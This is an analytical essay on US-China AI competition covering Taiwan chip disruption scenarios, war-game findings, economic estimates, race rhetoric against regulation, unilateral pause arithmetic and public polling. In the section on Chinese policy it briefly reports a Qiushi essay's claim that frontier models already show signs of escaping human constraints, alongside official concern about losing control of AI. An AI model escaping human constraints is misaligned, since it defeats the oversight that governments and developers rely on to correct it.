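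The US government could respond by merging American projects, if the companies agreed quickly enough. Combining two projects of equal size would double the lead and gain another nine months against the faster Chinese project.

Equal compute wouldn't necessarily mean equally good models. But if AI had begun to automate its own research, the side gaining compute could also be the one whose research was speeding up.

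### War games and models that include AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the strongest claim about a Chinese victory, that an invasion of Taiwan could give China a decisive advantage and even make it the world's only great power. It argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, because China has committed to making its own chips. The argument is convincing for new chips, since the American side would lose far more of them. But China could lead in total compute only if Taiwanese production stayed offline for years while Chinese production grew quickly.

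*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur model from 2025, estimates when such a reversal could happen. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.) It starts with a leading American project that has about nine times as much compute as its Chinese rival. An invasion in November 2026 cuts the flow of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18. If both countries merge their projects, the Chinese side catches up with the American side in cumulative computing by late 2028. If only China merges its projects, this happens in early 2028, about 15 months after the invasion.

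These dates are probably much too early. The model assumes both countries lose Taiwanese chips, but its code lets Chinese compute keep growing fivefold a year. In a second version, progress depends on the square root of compute, so extra chips matter less. In that version, the United States keeps its lead unless China steals one of its AI models. The model is more useful for showing that mergers and security could matter as much as the date of the invasion.

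*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a war game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Taiwan was less decisive in these games. Players sometimes fought over it, but the fighting did not determine the outcome. Chip shortages slowed AI but did not stop it, and they made the world less stable. Several teams often developed extremely powerful AI on the same final turn, so many games had no single winner.

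The game's designers chose how much each resource helped a team, which limits what the game can show about a real shortage. The lessons also come from the three people who ran most of the games, and the last game was in July 2024. RAND ran an exercise on Taiwan's chips with American officials and companies in 2022 and said the results were not definitive. Such games are better evidence of how leaders might react to a shortage than of how much compute they would lose.

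### What the world economy would lose

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year. The table shows its estimates of how much GDP would fall.

| Economy | War | Year-long blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

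China would therefore lose a larger share of its economy than the United States, although the American side would lose more AI chips. In a war, South Korea would lose a larger share than either, at 23%. An older RAND estimate cited by Defense Priorities is much worse for China. In that estimate, a year of severe war would reduce China's GDP by 25% to 35% and US GDP by 5% to 10%.

Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries can't substitute for missing chips, so a 60% loss of advanced chips means 60% less production of advanced electronics. Similar assumptions about Russian gas proved far too pessimistic, but the cut in chip supply would be much deeper, and one type of advanced chip rarely replaces another. The estimates also leave out some possible losses, such as those from Chinese bans on mineral exports, and might understate a stock market crash. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth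 $14 trillion, and if their shares collapsed, these companies might not be able to afford all the AI chips that other factories could still make.

### Whether Taiwan's chips deter an attack or invite one

Many people in Taiwan and abroad have hoped that its chips act as a "silicon shield", because China would hesitate to attack factories it depends on and the United States would have a strong reason to defend them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the AI race may be turning the factories into a target. Export controls have cut China off from many Taiwanese chips, so it would lose less if the factories stopped, while the American lead in AI depends on those factories. If Chinese leaders believed that this lead was about to become permanent, an attack could serve both to unify Taiwan with China and to slow American AI.

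They also argue that cutting off Taiwan will do less harm to the United States as American chip factories grow, so China would have a reason to act before that happens. To reduce the temptation, Stratechery proposes letting Huawei buy chips from TSMC while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories. That would give China more to lose, but it would also give Chinese developers more compute.

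This argument is weakest on timing, because cutting off chip deliveries would take years to erase a large lead. China would have to attack long before it knew whether the lead would be permanent. If it waited for clear evidence, attacking data centres would slow the United States more than attacking Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves think politics will matter more to Beijing than AI, and that Chinese leaders may not believe AGI is close. But those leaders might still overestimate what an attack would achieve.

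Defense Priorities argues that China has little to gain by seizing the factories, because the United States and its allies could shut them down by withholding supplies. Japan in 1941 was in a different position, because it could use the oil fields it captured. The argument is a good reason to doubt that China would benefit from invading to capture the chip industry, but it is much weaker if China's aim is to keep chips from the United States, since idle factories would serve that purpose. Defense Priorities published the argument in 2022, when few governments thought about AI in these terms.

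It doesn't rely on the silicon shield either, arguing that China would accept enormous costs to prevent Taiwan's permanent separation. The Council on Foreign Relations agrees that China wants Taiwan regardless of its chips. It notes that Chinese regulators are considering banning Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries such as TSMC, which would make little sense if Beijing were planning to take over the factories for their output. But if China stopped using TSMC, it would also have less reason to spare the factories.

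Other kinds of dependence could still restrain China. IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that a third of China's imports passed through the strait in 2024. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) ask whether chokepoints such as ASML's machines can deter a war. Such chokepoints can deter one only if Chinese leaders expect an embargo to last and care more about the harm it would do than about unification.

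Americans disagree about how to respond to their dependence on Taiwan's chip factories. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country trying to win the AI race can't let its main rival control the industry the race depends on. Goldstein thinks the factories can't justify war with a nuclear power, and Defense Priorities adds that such a war would cost far more than the chip shortage it was meant to prevent. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* adds that moving production to America may weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chips.

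China might also gain control without an invasion, a possibility that the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* explores. If Taiwan gave in to pressure and its engineers stayed, foreign suppliers would have less reason to leave than after a war, and the factories might keep running. The United States would then have to choose between buying chips from factories under Chinese control and helping to shut them down. Bloomberg Economics thinks the United States might extend its export controls to Taiwan.

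## Whether there is a race, and what calling it one does

The United States and China are rivals in AI, but there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build AGI when American companies and politicians began saying it was. The evidence is less clear in late 2026, because Chinese companies now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Calling the rivalry a race has given companies an argument against regulation, though it doesn't always work, and has made cooperation harder.

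### The argument that the race began as a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as "a fiction" and is still largely one. He wrote that nobody can race alone (a passage Amadori and colleagues quote) and that the strong version of the story came almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. But he finds it plausible that AI could one day give its leading developer a lasting advantage.

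Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China, a news magazine, that most influential advisers to China's government doubted that AGI was close. They also reported that Beijing had not made AGI a national target and that its plans concentrated on adoption. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, a huge state effort like the one that built the first atomic bomb. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, as a state AGI project would require. It also reports that Zhipu, the developer also known as Z.ai, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

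These sources are not independent, because Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write. Public documents also can't rule out a secret programme. But a project using most of China's advanced chips would be hard to hide from the companies that lost them, so the apparent absence of such a project is fairly good evidence that none exists.

The claim that race language is almost exclusively Western is weaker. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, an article for the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, that China had entered the first tier of AI development and was at a critical moment. 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, describes an escalating contest between models in which every major country wants a commanding position. Other Chinese writers reject this view. In July, Huan Yu Ping (2026),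 a byline in the party newspaper People's Daily, urged countries to give up "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games". Chinese leaders can want their industry to beat America's without believing that the first country to reach AGI will gain power over the other.

### What changed in 2026

Chinese AI companies' ambitions now sound more like American ones. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the race was among American companies, but if the blogger is right, more than one Chinese company is also trying to win it. The Chinese companies still have far less money and compute than the American ones,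 and their aims aren't necessarily their government's.

The Chinese government has also become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. Its internet regulator first described it in a 2024 safety framework, and a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents. In July President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

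In November Qiushi published a much starker warning, 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), which says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that an intelligence explosion could give AI goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers think the essay expresses only the journal's view, and it does not call for slower development. It also blames repeated rounds of export controls for destroying the trust needed to cooperate on military AI and risk assessment. Qiushi's follow-up, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposes cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

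The two governments have begun to talk but have agreed on very little. On 26 September 2026, they agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The same day, President Trump told reporters that the United States should not cooperate with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

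Trump sounded more willing after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said they had agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting gives little detail. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier, so the two governments are discussing limits on AI while each still tries to stay ahead of the other.

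### Race language as an argument against regulation

American technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Senate that year restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission to the White House and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. A political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million and opposes policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority.

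This is good evidence that companies find the argument useful, but weaker evidence that it changes laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but the reason he gave was that it covered the largest and most expensive models regardless of use. A year later he signed a milder law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters had warned of losing to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

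Race language can support opposing policies, and a government's choice depends on what it thinks it is racing towards. The Biden administration used race language to justify strict export controls, while Nvidia uses it to argue for selling more chips.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri examines whether deregulation would help a country that really was in a race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it works only if three assumptions hold:

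| Assumption | Abiri's objection | How well the objection holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Extra speed produces a lasting lead | The gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months | Percentages are a poor measure, but the lag in months is also short |
| Regulation slows companies down a lot | Clear rules reduce uncertainty, and environmental rules have usually had small effects on competitiveness | Plausible, but AI rules could cost more than environmental ones |
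| Being faster makes the country safer | Rivals and criminals soon get the same dangerous abilities, with fewer safeguards in place | Strong for cyberattacks and biological weapons, weaker if a short lead could be decisive |

Whether the second assumption holds depends on what the law requires. If every new American model had to wait a month for safety tests, the American lead in publicly available models would shrink by about a month. But companies could continue their research during the tests, so the lead in the best internal models might hardly change. A law that made companies halt research would reduce the lead much more.

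Abiri's first objection also needs a qualification. Each American advantage has disappeared within months, but American companies have stayed ahead since 2023 by producing new ones quickly enough. A country that keeps its lead this way could fall behind if it slowed down.

Abiri also warns that each country's deregulation gives others a reason to deregulate. China's recent behaviour doesn't fit this warning well, since China has added rules for AI agents while the United States removed some of its own.

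### Whether companies take less care

Simple models of teams trading safety for speed support the theory that racing reduces caution. Officials sometimes say they would accept less safety for more speed. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI pursue the goals people intend. Arbel and Tokson also worry that armed forces will hand too many decisions to AI because human checks take time.

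The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the extreme case as a "suicide region", where both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. A company would normally refuse to build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but it might go ahead if it thought a rival would otherwise build it and use it against everyone else.

Companies' behavior is harder to link to China. In the war games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, people playing AI companies usually behaved less responsibly than those playing either government. That shows what players expect of companies, and perhaps how commercial competition affects them, but not that talk of China made them careless.

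Company leaders have also publicly asked to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models. He called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies and common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, according to Ferguson's *AIpocalypse Now* (2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call to slow down. A day after Amodei's appeal, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

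This episode suggests that companies feel pressure from one another and want a rule that would slow all of them. It also shows how race language can obstruct such a rule, because the president used China as a reason to reject the industry's own request. But the companies would still compete for customers and investors if nobody mentioned China. Without comparing companies that believe in the race with similar ones that don't, nobody can say how much of their haste comes from that belief.

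### The security dilemma and the missile gap

A security dilemma arises when one country's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to another. The second country does the same, and both end up less safe although neither wanted conflict. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes American technology controls and China's responses as a "snowball effect". The United States restricts chips to protect its lead, China looks for something it can withhold in return, and each sees the other's move as proof of hostility.

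AI makes this problem worse because the same model can defend a computer network or attack one. On 13 September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. An American company may limit access to such a model to keep it from criminals, but a Chinese official sees a powerful hacking tool that only Americans and their partners can use.

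Race language can also weaken people on the other side who want restraint. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for anyone in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but such an effect would be difficult to see from outside China.

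The "missile gap" of the 1950s shows how far a false estimate can drive a race. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy promised to close the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign.

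In 1961, photographs from American spy satellites largely settled the question of whether the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. It had about four ready to launch, while the United States already had dozens. Kennedy's government kept building anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to compensate for Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union then built enough long-range missiles to overtake the United States in numbers around 1970.

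The closest parallel in AI is from 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer.

The AI case differs from the missile gap in two important ways. First, Kennedy argued that the United States had to build because it was behind, while Trump argues that it must not slow down because it is ahead. If both arguments lead to the same policy, correcting the estimate of who is ahead may not change much. Second, satellites could count missiles, but they can't measure an AI model's ability. Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so each government could overestimate its own strength or its rival's. They don't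 think China is yet determined to reach superintelligence first, and they warn that the United States could provoke it into trying.

### Arbel and Tokson's case that there is no finish line

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson think the word "race" is wrong even if both countries are trying as hard as they can. The space race had a clear end when Americans landed on the Moon. In AI, each new model is followed by a better one, and the trailing country can keep competing after losing any particular stage. They therefore see a continuing competition in which a temporary lead brings only small rewards.

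They argue that the only way to win an arms race for good is to use a temporary advantage to disable the other side permanently. That would mean conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research and watching it afterwards, or threatening it with annihilation. If "winning" means this, they write, politicians should say so and let the public debate it.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that the leader's progress helps its rivals. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. They don't expect the leader to keep its customers either, since users can switch to a cheaper or faster model. They think the United States should compete by making AI that is more useful and reliable, and weigh the costs and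 benefits of regulation as it does for medicines or cars.

Their argument works well against the idea that a few months' lead in chatbots will determine how the century turns out. It is weaker on two points. First, a competition with no finish line can still have a turning point, because a temporary advantage could decide a war or crisis that happened while it lasted. Second, they assume that self-improving AI won't progress exponentially, on the grounds that most technologies run into diminishing returns and AI will need more hardware and electricity. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely could accept almost everything else they say and still want to reach it first.

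### Three replies from those who want to stay ahead

Some people who accept these criticisms still think the United States has to compete hard, partly because the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. In a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The evidence for a rivalry is overwhelming, and includes export controls, mineral restrictions and military programmes on both sides. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also expect it to continue. But a rivalry doesn't have to be a race to AGI, and the difference affects policy. Two rivals can both gain from hospitals that use AI well or from an agreement on nuclear weapons, but only one can reach AGI first.

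Another reply, from Aschenbrenner, is that a clear lead gives the leader time to work on safety. This is true, but the leader has to be willing to use up some of its lead. In September 2026, leading companies asked Trump to use some of the US lead, which he described as large. He replied that people who wanted brakes were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". A different president might decide otherwise, but the argument is weak support for racing under a government that tries to extend every lead.

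In the Intelligence Rising war games that China won, the players had often reduced the risks from AI as far as possible. Some of the organisers, who live in Britain and the United States, gradually became more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected Western countries' independence. They would still prefer their own side to win, but consider such an outcome far better than a global catastrophe. People who fear authoritarian rule more than losing control of AI would rank these outcomes differently, and role-playing games can't show which fear is better founded.

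The hardest reply to answer is that China may not reciprocate American restraint. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on LessWrong, describes how someone could conclude that racing is justified if there is no coordination, but calls the argument sloppy and says such racing would be deeply regrettable. China first responded to Amodei's appeal by refusing it, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. It also dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

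A country that is behind has reason to distrust the leading country's proposal that everyone slow down, because a slowdown would prolong the lead. The American government had not offered to slow down either, so China was rejecting an idea from American companies. Nobody yet knows how China would respond if the American government proposed a slowdown that included inspections or access to chips.

If the United States holds back and China does not, how much of its lead the United States loses depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying American methods. Suppose that American models are seven months ahead, the average that Epoch AI found, and that American companies stop improving them for a while. The table compares two cases: China continues at full speed, or it slows to half speed because it has less to copy.

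| Length of the American pause | American lead if China continues at full speed | American lead if China slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 5 months | 1 month |

The United States could therefore tolerate a three-month pause even if China did nothing in return, but a year's pause would be a serious gamble. If knowledge leaks quickly, as Arbel and Tokson claim, the United States would lose less by pausing alone, because a follower that depends on the leader has to slow down with it. The calculation leaves out compute, which would continue to favour the United States during a pause. It also leaves out the possibility that China reacts to American speed. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues more generally that a bet can look good until one considers how the other side will respond,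 as the United States found after it built the atomic bomb.

### What Americans say in surveys

In most polls, Americans prefer safety to speed, but their answers depend heavily on what the question mentions. The table compares polls from 2024 and 2025, including two on California's bill SB 1047.

| Poll and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025, 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% for keeping rules, 9% for speed |
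| AI Policy Institute, summer 2024, about 1,000 Americans | Is it better to take a careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or to move as fast as possible and be the first country with extremely powerful AI? | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans for care |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024, Californians | Do you support SB 1047, which would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had been careless? | 59% support, 20% oppose |
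| California Chamber of Commerce, 2024, Californians | Do you support SB 1047, which would create a new regulator and could expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars? | 28% support, 46% oppose |

Support for the same bill fell by half when the question described fines and bureaucrats instead of safety tests. Both organisations had a side, since the AI Policy Institute favours regulation and the Chamber opposed the bill. The institute's question about being first is also loaded, because one option mentions terrorists and the other offers no benefit except being first. An opponent could have asked whether the United States should slow down and let the Chinese government control the most powerful AI, and would probably have got a very different answer.

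Gallup's question is more balanced, but it doesn't mention China. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most Americans therefore seem to want both safety rules and a lead, and these goals are compatible unless the rules would eliminate the lead. None of these questions specified how much a rule would reduce the lead, and someone who would accept a one-month delay might refuse a year's delay.
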